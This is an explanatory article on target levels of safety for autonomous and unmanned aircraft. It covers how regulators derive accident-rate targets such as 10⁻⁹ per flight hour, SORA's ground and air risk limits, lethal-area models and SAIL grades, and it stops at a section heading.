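# Target levels of safety for autonomous aircraft and how far they can be verified

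## What a target level of safety is

A target level of safety (TLS) is the highest rate at which an aviation authority will accept a specified undesired event, such as a mid-air collision or the loss of an aircraft. Authorities usually give it per hour of flight. They use these targets to decide how far apart aircraft must fly, how reliable equipment must be and which drone flights to permit. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, defines it more loosely as the level of risk "considered acceptable in particular circumstances" (reproduced in *target level of safety* by ANAC, Brazil's aviation agency).

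Most of these targets date from a time when every aircraft had a pilot. An autonomous aircraft makes flight decisions without relying on a pilot to correct them, and its designers must show that it meets similar targets. The accepted accident rates are often too low to check by flying the aircraft and counting accidents, so their safety case then depends on calculation, simulation and many assumptions.

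### The parts of a target

One example comes from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic management. Its Safety Regulation Commission's requirement *ESARR 4* caps the probability that air traffic management directly contributes to a commercial transport aircraft accident at 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, according to SKYbrary's *Quantitative Safety Levels* (2024).

The target covers accidents to which air traffic management directly contributed, so an engine fire in cruise does not count. The rate is measured per flight hour and works out at one accident in about 65 million flight hours. The target applies to people aboard commercial aircraft, but not to glider pilots or people on the ground under the flight path.

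The number means something different if any of these parts changes. ICAO's *Safety Report* (2024) lists 66 accidents to large scheduled aircraft in 35.25 million flights in 2023, including one fatal accident that killed 72 people. That year's record can be stated as 1.87 accidents, 0.03 fatal accidents or two deaths per million flights, or as 17 deaths per billion passengers. The number of deaths per fatal accident also varies. *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), reports three fatal accidents and three deaths for Europe in 2024, against 11 fatal accidents and 301 deaths elsewhere. A limit on fatal accidents therefore limits deaths only when combined with a stated number of deaths per accident.

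When two airliners collide and crash, there is one collision but two aircraft are lost, so anyone setting a target has to specify which it counts. A failure condition comes earlier in the chain of causes than an accident. It is an effect on the aircraft or on people caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all altitude displays. Many failure conditions end in an uneventful landing, so their rate is not an accident rate. *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a EUROCONTROL method paper, compared existing targets with the full range of accident types and flight phases and found many gaps and inconsistencies.

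Converting between units takes one more number, the length of a flight. A European risk scheme in *Multi-ANSP Safety Assessment* assumes 1.66 airborne hours per flight. On that assumption the air traffic target becomes

1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per hour × 1.66 hours per flight ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight,

or one accident in about 39 million flights. The 25 accidents in ICAO's *EUR 2025 Annual Safety Report*, at 2.70 per million departures, imply about 9.3 million departures a year in ICAO's European region. With traffic of that size the target would allow roughly one such accident every four years.

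Converting a probability per flight into one per hour can mislead when the danger lasts only part of the flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) addresses this in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on equipment failures in large aeroplanes. Normally an engineer takes the probability of a failure condition during a flight of average length and divides it by that length in hours. Suppose a fault can do harm only at landing, with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, on an aircraft whose average flight lasts eight hours. Dividing by eight gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within a limit of 10⁻⁹, even though the hours in cruise do not make the landing any safer. The FAA instead tells the engineer to divide by one hour, which gives 4 × 10⁻⁹, so the design misses the limit. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours to flights because time of exposure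 relates best to people's lives. That is reasonable for a passenger comparing risks, but an engineer judging a landing system needs the FAA's correction.

### The severity ladder and the origin of 10⁻⁹

For equipment on large aircraft, regulators do not set one rate for every failure. They allow a failure condition to be more frequent the less harm it does. The FAA and EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, which includes the European guidance on the same subject, share this ladder:

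| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on people | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Slightly more work for the crew; some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins | Significantly more work; distress, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins | A crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
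| Catastrophic | Normally loss of the aircraft | Multiple deaths | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

Each step down the table divides the permitted probability by a hundred. This spacing is a convention, and the air traffic scheme in *Multi-ANSP Safety Assessment* uses a different one, in which the second, third and fourth severity classes may occur a thousand, ten thousand and a million times as often as the worst. Besides meeting the limits in the table, an aircraft must have no single failure that can lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

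The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, by the FAA's account, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to the design of aircraft systems. They reasoned that a new design should do no worse, which gave a ceiling for all system-caused catastrophes together. Then they shared the ceiling among an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions:

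10⁻⁶ severe accidents per hour × 0.1 from systems = 10⁻⁷ per hour

10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each

Without the division by a hundred, EASA explains, nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the 10⁻⁷ ceiling until engineers had analysed every system on board numerically and added up the results. A fixed allowance lets the brake designers finish their calculation without waiting for the autopilot designers.

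Only part of this calculation came from data. The rate of one accident per million hours came from historical evidence, rounded to a power of ten, and the tenth attributed to aircraft systems was a rough estimate from the same history. The requirement that new aircraft be no worse than old ones is a policy, and a modest one. The figure of a hundred failure conditions was assumed "arbitrarily", according to both EASA's guidance and the older *System Design and Analysis* from its predecessor, the Joint Aviation Authorities. Giving each failure condition an equal share of the risk was a convenience, since there is no reason to expect them all to be equally hard to prevent.

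The National Academies' *Assessing the Risks of Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) is harsher. Its committee calls each of the numbers "a supposition" and adds that the count of 100 is "not easily validated" for new systems such as unmanned aircraft. This seems too strong for the accident rate, which was based on past records. (The committee gives that rate per flight and the regulators give it per hour, but at 1.66 hours per flight the two differ by two thirds, which is less than the rounding elsewhere in the derivation.) The committee is right about the count of 100, which matters most for autonomous aircraft. *RA 1230*, a British military regulation on design targets, acknowledges that a simple remotely piloted aircraft may have fewer catastrophic failure conditions and a more complex one may have more. An aircraft with a thousand of them, each exactly at 10⁻⁹ per hour, would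 pass every individual check, but their combined rate would be 10⁻⁶ per hour, equal to the historical accident rate from all causes.

A successful type might have 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, or 60 million hours in total. One failure condition at 10⁻⁹ per hour would be expected to occur 0.06 times in those hours, which fits the regulators' description of an "extremely improbable" condition as one they do not anticipate in the life of the whole fleet. The hundred conditions originally assumed, all at that limit, would be expected to produce six catastrophes. Real designs do not put every condition at its limit, but meeting the limit for each one does not guarantee that a catastrophe is extremely improbable over the life of the fleet.

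The 10⁻⁹ that engineers often call the safety target for airliners is strictly a safety objective, the maximum probability allowed for one failure condition. It was derived from 10⁻⁷, which is closer to a target level of safety. The FAA states that its probability values are not goals or expectations for accident rates. It has left them unchanged since Concorde because it judges that aircraft remain acceptably safe in service.

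In 2023 there was one fatal accident in 35.25 million flights. At 1.66 hours per flight, that is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, roughly one-sixtieth of the one-in-a-million rate from which the derivation starts. One year with one fatal accident is weak evidence, and "fatal" and "severe" accidents are not the same, but safety has clearly improved. *Consistent and up-to-date aviation safety targets* (2016) criticizes many aviation targets for being decades old and never revised to reflect the improvement.

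### Target, record and proof

A target level of safety is a decision about what accident rate to accept, and it does not depend on how aircraft actually perform. A measured accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the exposure over which they happened. Both differ from a demonstrated bound, which is a claim, at a stated confidence, that the true rate is below some value.

A measured accident rate can change by chance even when the underlying rate stays the same. ICAO reports that Europe's rate rose almost 10 per cent, from 2.46 accidents per million departures in 2024 to 2.70 in 2025. Over 9.3 million departures, that is a difference of about two accidents. If accidents happen independently, chance alone typically moves a yearly count of 25 up or down by about five. The increase is therefore very little evidence that flying in Europe became more dangerous.

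The gap is wider for rarer events. If European air traffic management ran exactly at its target for ten years, with 9.3 million departures a year, it would be expected to contribute directly to about 2.4 accidents, and there would still be a 9 per cent chance of none. Ten years without such an accident would give a measured rate of zero, which would not be credible as the true rate. They would support about 91 per cent confidence that the true rate is below the target, provided that it held steady over the decade. Even that conclusion requires more than ninety million flights, far more than a new aircraft type has before approval. Brooker (2007), in *Are There Good Air Traffic Management Safety Indicators For Very Safe Systems?*, describes this as the drawback of an excellent record, because the underlying rate of mid-air collisions, and any change in it, becomes very hard to estimate.

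Experience can count more heavily against a design than for it. The JAA warned engineers that a history without a particular failure "can never be enough" to dismiss it as practically impossible if that single failure would be catastrophic. The FAA does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ on its own where relevant experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. Such a probability is predicted from component failure rates and assumptions about independence, and one event in service can show that an assumption was wrong.

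### Automatic, remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft

Aviation documents use "autonomous" loosely. EASA's guidance on cockpits defines automation as the "autonomous execution of a task" that the flight crew starts with a high-level command. An autopilot that holds 35,000 feet is automatic in this sense because a pilot chooses the altitude, watches the result and can take over. In a remotely piloted aircraft, the pilot makes the decisions from the ground over a radio link. An autonomous aircraft makes the decisions itself and is designed not to rely on a pilot to catch its mistakes.

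A real aircraft can move between these descriptions. A remotely piloted drone that loses its radio link has to hold its position, fly home or land with nobody able to correct it. "Increasingly autonomous" is therefore often a better description than "autonomous", and it is useful for a safety case to identify which duties the pilot no longer performs.

On an airliner, the crew look out for other aircraft, judge the weather ahead, notice faults that trigger no warning, decide whether and where to divert, and fly by hand when the automation disengages. A remote pilot still makes most of these judgements but cannot see out of the window or feel the aircraft move. A fully autonomous aircraft must do all of these tasks itself, using a detect-and-avoid function to find other aircraft and manoeuvre clear of them. Removing the crew may harm safety in some ways and improve it in others. EASA says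 that flight crews contribute positively to safety because they can assess changing conditions and make reasoned decisions, but it also notes that crew performance and error were significant factors in a majority of accidents to large aeroplanes.

Removing the pilot changes how the safety calculation treats responses to failures. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. If a warning is recognisable and the response demands neither exceptional skill nor excessive work, the analysis may therefore assume that the crew takes the corrective action successfully, which in effect gives the pilot a failure probability of zero. An automated system that takes over the same response has failure conditions of its own, and its designers must account for them.

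Removing the crew also changes how severe a failure is judged to be, because the middle severity classes describe how hard the crew have to work. Losing the autopilot in cruise might be a major failure condition on an airliner, because the pilots can fly by hand, and the permitted probability would be 10⁻⁵ per hour. On a passenger aircraft with no pilots, the same loss could be catastrophic. The permitted probability would then be 10⁻⁹ per hour, ten thousand times lower, even if the equipment is the same.

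The traditional allocation of one tenth of the accident rate to system failures also stops working for autonomous aircraft. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots' decisions caused half of the historical one accident per million hours. A machine that made those decisions exactly as well as the pilots would add 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour to the 10⁻⁷ already attributed to systems. The aircraft would then exceed the limit for systems sixfold, even though passengers would be no worse off than before. Much of the added risk would also come from software errors. *RA 1230* states that engineers cannot assign these a predicted failure probability; regulators control them through development assurance levels, which specify how rigorous the development work must be.

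When an aircraft carries neither a pilot nor passengers, the people a safety target protects also change. The National Academies point out that analysts of crewed aircraft concentrate on the people aboard, because they face far more risk than anyone on the ground. With nobody aboard, the analysis turns to third parties, and the aircraft can be lost without hurting anyone.

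## Choosing whom to protect and what number to set

When a drone with nobody aboard crashes, it can kill only people on the ground or in another aircraft. Crewed aviation has rarely killed people on the ground, so its overall accident rate is a poor guide to the danger a bystander faces. *Evaluating the Risk of Unmanned Aircraft Ground Impacts* (Dalamagkidis, Valavanis and Piegl) cites US records from 1984 to 2004 that show 5.60 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per flight hour, 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ fatal accidents per flight hour and 1.48 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per flight hour that killed someone on the ground. About one fatal accident in 74 killed a bystander. A regulator who wants drones to be as safe as crewed aircraft could mean any of these three rates, and the highest is nearly 380 times the lowest.

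### Whose risk counts

The *UAS BVLOS ARC Final Report* (2022), written by an FAA advisory committee on drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, distinguishes people aboard the aircraft (first parties), people aboard other aircraft (second parties) and people on the ground (third parties). The committee recommends separate risk limits for the air and the ground, partly because people who board an aircraft accept the risks of aviation, unlike people on the ground.

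*Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations* (Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh, 2020) instead defines a third party as anyone who has no part in the drone flight and gains nothing directly from it. Under this definition, the passengers of an airliner that collides with a delivery drone are third parties, as is a pedestrian hit by the wreckage. This definition seems better because passengers agree to the risks of their own flight, but buying a ticket is not obviously consent to the risks from other people's delivery drones.

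### The targets in SORA

European regulators set numbers for both groups through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for authorising drone operations according to risk. Its authors are the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a forum of national aviation authorities. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) adopts edition 2.5 of the method, with these targets:

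| People protected | Where | Maximum rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | Anywhere | 10⁻⁶ deaths |
| In other aircraft | Mainly uncontrolled airspace, where pilots look out and keep themselves apart | 10⁻⁷ mid-air collisions |
| In other aircraft | Mainly controlled airspace, where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart | 10⁻⁹ mid-air collisions |

The ground target counts deaths and the air targets count collisions, so comparing them requires assuming how many people die in a collision. Suppose, for illustration, that a collision in uncontrolled airspace kills the two people in a light aircraft and one in controlled airspace kills 150 people in an airliner. The air targets then allow 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, respectively. Although they differ a hundredfold in collisions per hour, they are nearly equal in deaths per hour, and both are several times stricter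 than the ground target.

EASA instead justifies the values by saying that they keep the risk to third parties no greater than the risk from crewed aviation, which society already accepts. US records only partly fit this claim. The FAA's committee counted about 11.6 mid-air collisions a year among aircraft flying under visual flight rules, and about 25 million hours of such flying in the peak year. Each collision involves two aircraft, so an aircraft's chance of being in one was about 9 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. SORA's target for uncontrolled airspace is roughly nine times stricter.

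For people on the ground, the comparison goes the other way. Clothier and Wu (2012), in *A Review of System Safety Failure Probability Objectives for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, use historical US rates of 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ ground deaths per flight hour for general aviation (mostly private and light commercial flying) and 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ for airlines. SORA's limit of 10⁻⁶ is 12 times the first rate and 32 times the second. An older survey cited by Dalamagkidis and colleagues puts the general aviation rate at 4.7 × 10⁻⁷, about half SORA's limit. The two general aviation figures differ more than fivefold, so "no greater than crewed aviation" is a loose constraint.

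EASA excludes people who take part in the operation from its targets, since they should give informed consent. It leaves collisions between two drones to a later edition. Jiang and colleagues found in 2020 that neither SORA nor the European certification guidance counted people killed on the ground by wreckage from a mid-air collision.

SORA does not cover carrying people. In Europe a pilotless air taxi belongs to the "certified" category, where the manufacturer must get the design approved much as it would for a conventional aircraft. With passengers, the people most at risk are again those on board. For the largest unmanned aircraft, JARUS keeps the airliner figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each catastrophic failure condition, according to Jiang and colleagues.

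### Three ways to justify a number

Regulators usually start from an "equivalent level of safety", the principle that drones should be at least as safe as crewed aircraft. In *Safety risk posed to persons on the ground by commercial UAS-based services*, Blom and Jiang say this is commonly read as comparing the danger to people on the ground per flight hour. JARUS began with a different reading in its system safety guidance, AMC RPAS.1309, which sets targets to match the accident rate of a comparable crewed aircraft.

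Clothier and Wu examined the 2011 draft of that guidance. Its drafters started from the accident rate of each class of crewed aircraft and divided it up in much the same way as the airliner rules. The draft limited the combined rate of all catastrophic failure conditions to 10⁻⁷ per hour for a large unmanned transport and 10⁻⁴ per hour for drones lighter than any crewed class.

The draft treated any failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing as one that kills several people. On a crewed aircraft this is a reasonable shortcut, because there is always somebody on board wherever the aircraft happens to be. A drone may come down in an empty field. Clothier and Wu therefore calculated the expected deaths on the ground:

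deaths per hour = crashes per hour × lethal area × people per unit of area

The lethal area is the strip of ground that the aircraft sweeps at head height as it glides in. Everyone standing there is assumed to be killed.

One of their examples is the ScanEagle, a fixed-wing drone that weighs 15.4 kg and has a wingspan of about three metres. At the draft's limit of 10⁻⁴ crashes per hour, it would kill people on the ground at the same rate as general aviation if it flew over land with six people per square kilometre, and at a higher rate over denser areas. Those figures imply a lethal area of about 140 square metres, so a crash over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre would kill 0.14 people on average.

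The FAA's committee offers a third justification, which it calls an acceptable level of risk. It recommends separate limits for mid-air collisions and for people on the ground, each tied to the corresponding fatality rate in general aviation. Its "risk transference" argument is that the public already accepts some risk to have a task such as inspecting a power line done, so a new way of doing the task is acceptable if it is no more dangerous. The committee gives no figure, but the 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ that Clothier and Wu used can stand in for the ground limit.

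The three approaches allow the same 15 kg drone to crash this often:

| Basis of the limit | Limit per flight hour | Over 6 people per km² | Over 1,000 people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident rate (JARUS draft) | 10⁻⁴ crashes | Once in 10,000 hours | Once in 10,000 hours |
| Deaths on the ground (SORA) | 10⁻⁶ deaths | Once in 840 hours | Once in 140,000 hours |
| General aviation's ground deaths (FAA committee) | 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ deaths | Once in 10,000 hours | Once in 1.7 million hours |

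These figures apply each limit directly, whereas an operator using SORA would look up a risk class. They still show how the choice of basis affects the strictness of the limit. The JARUS draft is stricter than SORA below about 70 people per square kilometre and looser above that. Over the suburb it would allow 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour, fourteen times SORA's target.

Clothier and Wu ran the comparison across Australia. At the draft's limit, the ScanEagle would pose an unacceptable risk over only 0.98 per cent of the land, but 95.4 per cent of the population lives there. The Global Hawk weighs more than eleven tonnes and has a much larger lethal area, but it could fly over places with up to 109 people per square kilometre at an acceptable risk because its permitted failure rate was a thousand times lower.

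The assumption about who could be killed matters as much as the limit. The FAA's committee cites a survey in which Americans spent about 87 per cent of their time in buildings and 6 per cent in vehicles. If a crash endangered only the remaining 7 per cent, who are outdoors, the JARUS draft would allow about 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour over the suburb, the same as SORA. Some roofs will not stop a 15 kg aircraft, so the actual figure lies between this one and the figure that treats everyone as exposed.

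Researchers also disagree about how much impact energy it takes to kill a person. Dalamagkidis and colleagues compare two published models whose estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand, partly because one describes a one-pound object and the other a thousand-pound object. They propose a limit of 10⁻⁷ ground deaths per hour and their own formula, which accounts for impact energy and shelter. On that basis, an 8 kg model helicopter would be allowed to crash once every 93 hours at a guarded site with few people, but only once every 18,336 hours during a search over a city.

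The JARUS approach still has some advantages. A manufacturer can design to a fixed failure rate without knowing where its customers will fly, and an inspector can check the aircraft once. A limit on deaths requires population figures for every route, and the FAA's committee doubts that these are good enough. A regulator cannot tell from published density whether people are indoors or a crowd has gathered for a parade. The committee suggests treating a drone that quickly crosses a road differently from one that circles over people.

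JARUS replaced the draft with a later version in 2015. According to a table by Jiang and colleagues, that version allows each catastrophic failure condition on a light unmanned aircraft to occur at most 10⁻⁶ times per hour if the aircraft's systems are simple, and 10⁻⁷ if they are complex. "Catastrophic" there means one or more deaths, whereas in the rules for crewed aircraft it means several. EASA listed the guidance in *SC-RPAS.1309-01* (2015), its special condition on the safety of drone systems.

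How much risk people should accept is still an open question. Dalamagkidis and colleagues list earlier proposals that range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ ground deaths per hour. One pair of researchers chose 10⁻⁸ because they guessed that the public does not see the benefits of drones and so will tolerate fewer deaths. The FAA's committee guessed that the benefits will make people more tolerant, so it considers matching general aviation's safety level conservative.

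*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) quotes the committee's recommendation that the limit should be "no more restrictive than the accepted fatality rates of general aviation". Equivalence normally sets a minimum level of safety, but this wording also sets a maximum on what the regulator may demand. The Helicopter Association International, which took part in the committee, refused to support its report and said that the recommendations would greatly increase the risk to aircraft already flying at low altitude.

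### When acceptable flights add up

All three approaches average risk over a flight hour, so the permitted number of deaths grows with traffic. Suppose that delivery companies make 10,000 flights a day over a district of 50,000 people, and that each flight spends 15 minutes above it. That is 2,500 flight hours a day, or 912,500 a year. If every flight exactly meets SORA's ground target, then

912,500 hours × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour ≈ 0.9 deaths per year

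0.9 deaths ÷ 50,000 residents ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per resident per year.

With 20 flights a day, the figure would be about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The residents would face 500 times the risk, even though no individual flight would be more dangerous.

This is the objection that Jiang and colleagues raise. They found that no European or US method they reviewed adds up the contributions of many flights over the same area. As a remedy they borrow measures from airports and chemical plants. "Collective risk" is the expected number of deaths in an area in a year, the sum of the contributions of all flights. "Individual risk" is the yearly chance that flights kill an unprotected person who stays permanently at one spot. If flight *i* has a probability *rᵢ* of killing that person, the risk over *N* flights is

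R = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r_N),

which is very close to the sum of the *rᵢ* when each is tiny. The Netherlands limits individual risk to 10⁻⁶ per year in populated areas around airports, transport routes and hazardous installations. The average resident of the imaginary district is at 18 times that level. Somebody who lives beside the depot, where the routes converge, would be worse off.

Defenders of the hourly target can reply that it is a ceiling and that real drones will do better. EASA intends SORA's assumptions to be "both credible and conservative". But to meet the Dutch limit, the drones in this example would have to be eighteen times safer than the target requires.

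A stronger reply is that drones may take over journeys from motor vehicles, which also kill people, as the FAA's committee notes. If 10,000 deliveries a day removed enough vans from the district, its residents might be safer overall. But cheap delivery also creates new orders, and the flights that carry them replace no van trips. It also matters who gains, because a resident under the busiest route may never order anything.

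Crewed aviation arguably has the same problem, since more airline flights at a constant accident rate mean more accidents. But Jiang (2023), in *Safety Risk Assessment of Unmanned Aircraft System Operations for Urban Air Mobility*, observes that expected ground deaths per flight hour play only a marginal role in commercial aviation. Airport analysts instead use yearly risk to the population, which rises with traffic, and planners use maps of that risk to decide what to build nearby.

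The best argument for the hourly target is that an operator can meet it without knowing how many competitors fly over the same street. Under a yearly limit, some authority would have to divide the permitted risk among operators and decide what to do when a new one arrives. The authority would also need a model of where failing drones come down. Jiang built one for an imaginary parcel service in Delft, simulating crashes to estimate the yearly risk to residents. He reports that the uncertainty in its component models is not negligible.

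These are reasons to keep the hourly target for approving an aircraft or an operator, but they do not show that it protects a district. The FAA's committee more or less concedes this when it says that the agency may need to account for frequent flights over one area. Adding a separate yearly limit for each district would meet the objection, but it would require that extra administration.

A yearly limit also requires deciding whether one accident with ten deaths is worse than ten accidents with one death each. Some countries cap the yearly probability of an accident with *n* or more deaths at *C*/*n*ᵅ, where *C* is a constant. Jiang and colleagues give α = 1 for Britain, which makes the limit for ten or more deaths a tenth of the limit for one or more, and α = 2 for the Netherlands, which makes it a hundredth. The choice of α hardly matters for the risk that a small drone hits one or two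 people, but it matters a great deal for the risk that the drone brings down an airliner.

### Whether the rules ask too much

The accumulation objection implies that the targets are too weak. *Evolving the Decision-Making Paradigm* (2018), a chapter of the National Academies report on unmanned aircraft discussed earlier, complains instead that the FAA was too strict with small drones. It says the FAA scrutinised experimental crewed aircraft only lightly but acted as if a four-pound drone were more dangerous than a light sport aeroplane.

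The National Academies committee mainly argues that the FAA counted the risks a drone adds to aviation but ignored the risks it removes elsewhere. Helicopter accidents killed 14 film and television workers in the United States between 1980 and 2014, whereas a camera drone carries no crew. In 2005 the FAA refused to let a Global Hawk survey the damage from Hurricane Katrina, although it was fuelled and ready. The committee recommends allowing any operation that reduces the total risk to society, even if it introduces new aviation risks. Where there is too little data to calculate the risk, it would compare drones with everyday dangers, such as falling branches or cars hitting pedestrians, and would not necessarily set a target level.

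Judging flights by their net effect on risk across society would permit flights that are plainly worth making, but a net reduction can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. A film crew is safer with a drone, but the people under it may not be. Unlike a total for the whole of society, a target for third parties stops an operator from making its workers safer by putting bystanders at more risk.

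More recent complaints concern the numbers themselves. In 2024 EASA consulted on safety limits for drones in the highest-risk operations that SORA covers. According to EASA's *Comment-Response Document*, several commenters called limits such as 10⁻⁸ for a catastrophic failure condition arbitrary and overly conservative compared with crewed aviation. Some asked why drones needed more rigorous development than crewed vertical take-off aircraft. EASA answered that the limits follow from SORA's targets, which makes the rules consistent with one another but does not justify the targets.

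The ScanEagle example suggests that the complaint is right in some places and wrong in others. In records from 1984 to 2004, US crewed aircraft had about one accident every 18,000 flight hours. If everyone in the 15 kg drone's path over the suburb is exposed, SORA's target allows the drone only one crash every 140,000 hours, so it has to be about eight times as reliable as the crewed fleet. Over farmland with six people per square kilometre, the target allows it to crash about twenty times as often as crewed aircraft had accidents.

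## Dividing the target into requirements for the aircraft

SORA's ground target allows one death per million flight hours. An engineer choosing a motor cannot design to that number, because the same motor failure may kill nobody over a field and several people over a market. JARUS therefore converts the target into a maximum rate of losing control of the operation, which designers and operators can influence. EASA defines loss of control of the operation as any state whose outcome "highly relies on providence" or that no contingency procedure can handle. This includes crashes, flight outside the airspace set aside for the operation, and unplanned activation of the emergency system that ends a flight, even when nobody is hurt.

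### From deaths to losses of control

Annex F, the part of SORA that explains its theory, contains the ground-risk model. The model multiplies the same quantities as Clothier and Wu's formula, with losses of control in place of crashes:

deaths per hour = losses of control per hour × people per unit of area × lethal area × share of the risk left after mitigation

The loss-of-control rate includes all causes: faults in the aircraft, human error, bad weather and failures of outside services such as satellite navigation. The lethal area, which EASA calls the critical area, is the area where anyone standing would be killed. The last factor accounts for protection such as roofs or a parachute, and equals one if there is no protection.

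Suppose that an aircraft with a lethal area of 100 square metres flies over 500 people per square kilometre, with no mitigation. A hundred square metres is 0.0001 square kilometres, so

500 people per km² × 0.0001 km² = 0.05 expected deaths per loss of control

10⁻⁶ deaths per hour ÷ 0.05 deaths per loss of control = 2 × 10⁻⁵ losses of control per hour.

The operator may lose control once in 50,000 flight hours.

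The accuracy of this answer depends on the factors used to calculate it. Oh and Yoon (2022), in *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations*, review the values that other researchers have assumed. The assumed share of people in cities who are under shelter is 75 per cent in one study and 90 per cent in another, and the lower figure leaves two and a half times as many people exposed. For a drone of about 20 kg, one study assumes that half of all impacts on people are fatal, whereas others assume that every impact above about 80 or 90 joules is. Population density also varies, and Oh and Yoon used hourly counts of the people present in Seoul because a business district can have few residents but a large daytime population.

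The lethal area depends heavily on how the aircraft comes down. One formula in their review is

lethal area = 2(r + R)h / tan θ + π(r + R)²

where *r* and *h* are the radius and height of a person, *R* is the radius of the aircraft and θ is its angle to the ground at impact. For a person 1.8 metres tall with a radius of 0.3 metres, and an aircraft with a radius of 1.2 metres, the area is about 15 square metres at 35 degrees and 38 at 10 degrees. The shallower crash would cut the permitted loss-of-control rate by 60 per cent. JARUS modelled the descent of a fixed-wing aircraft, and EASA considers this conservative because such a crash affects a larger area than other kinds.

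In comments on the guidelines for calculating this area, which EASA published with its replies, the FAA argued that a multirotor drone is much more likely to lose some of its rotors than all of its power. It would then hit the ground under power, with more energy than the model assumes. The FAA recommended crash tests. EASA replied that tests would also need assumptions, about which failures are likely and how high and fast the drone is flying, and that it had used a simulation to calibrate its model for steep impacts. The JARUS model ignores sliding along the ground for drones under a metre, so lengthening a drone from 1.00 to 1.01 metres made the calculated area jump. Swiss manufacturers pointed this out, but EASA kept the assumption.

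### Ground risk classes and SAILs

Most operators look up a ground risk class in a table instead of doing this calculation. The column depends on the aircraft's size and maximum speed, and the row depends on the population density. Each row covers densities up to ten times higher than the row before. Moving up one row or one step in aircraft size generally adds one class. Each additional class therefore means roughly ten times as many expected deaths per loss of control.

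Flying where buildings shelter most people can lower the risk class by one or two, and so can equipment that softens the impact, such as a parachute. A reduction of two classes corresponds to removing about 99 per cent of the risk. In the example above, a parachute that lowered the class by two would raise the permitted rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻³ losses of control per hour. The aircraft could then fail a hundred times as often, provided that the parachute worked as well as the operator claimed.

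The final ground risk class then determines the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), a grade from I to VI. A SAIL corresponds to a loss-of-control rate of 10⁻ˢᴬᴵᴸ per hour, as Transpordiamet's *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment* explains, so an operation at SAIL II should lose control less than once in a hundred hours. Where there is practically no risk of meeting other aircraft, the scheme works out like this:

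| Final ground risk class | SAIL | Losses of control per hour | Expected deaths per loss of control that just meet 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | I | 10⁻¹ | 0.00001 |
| 3 | II | 10⁻² | 0.0001 |
| 4 | III | 10⁻³ | 0.001 |
| 5 | IV | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 |
| 6 | V | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 |
| 7 | VI | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |

Air risk can raise an operation's SAIL but never lower it. In the busiest class of airspace, every operation is at SAIL VI, even with a small drone over empty ground.

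The bands are coarse. If the aircraft in the example were five metres across and the density just under 500, it would fall in class 6 and SAIL V. Its permitted rate would be 10⁻⁵, half of what the exact calculation allows. At the same density, a three-metre aircraft would fall in class 5 and SAIL IV, with a permitted rate of 10⁻⁴. If its lethal area were also 100 square metres, it would cause an expected 5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, five times the target. An operator may instead calculate the lethal area and choose the matching column, but the operators with most reason to do so are those for whom the table is too strict.

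SORA is also stricter in that the operator must use the highest population density along the route. Egis' *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* reports that operators used to average it. If a drone spends 54 minutes of each hour over fields with five people per square kilometre and six minutes over a suburb with 500, the average is about 55. Using that average instead of the maximum would permit nine times as many losses of control. Averaging is correct for a limit on deaths per flight hour, but the time the drone spends over fields does not protect the people in the suburb. Annex F treats averaging as better suited to crewed aviation, where the passengers are at risk throughout the flight.

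At the lower grades nobody has to demonstrate the loss-of-control rate. EASA states that the SAIL "is not quantitative". The SAIL determines how thoroughly the operator must meet 17 operational safety objectives, on matters such as training, maintenance and design, and how much evidence the authority requires. At SAIL II an operator does not normally have to show the authority that the designer considered system safety and reliability. At SAIL III a declaration can be enough. JARUS expects an operation that meets the SAIL III objectives to achieve the rate of 10⁻³.

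In *Treatment of uncertainty in drone design verification*, Yilmaz and Selvik (2023) examined EASA's design requirements for SAIL III and IV and doubted that anyone knew whether the criteria were enough to keep risk at an acceptable level. An EASA project had scored candidate industry standards from zero to nine and recommended those above five. These scores can rank standards but cannot show that a drone built to one of them loses control less than once in 10,000 hours.

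### What containment adds

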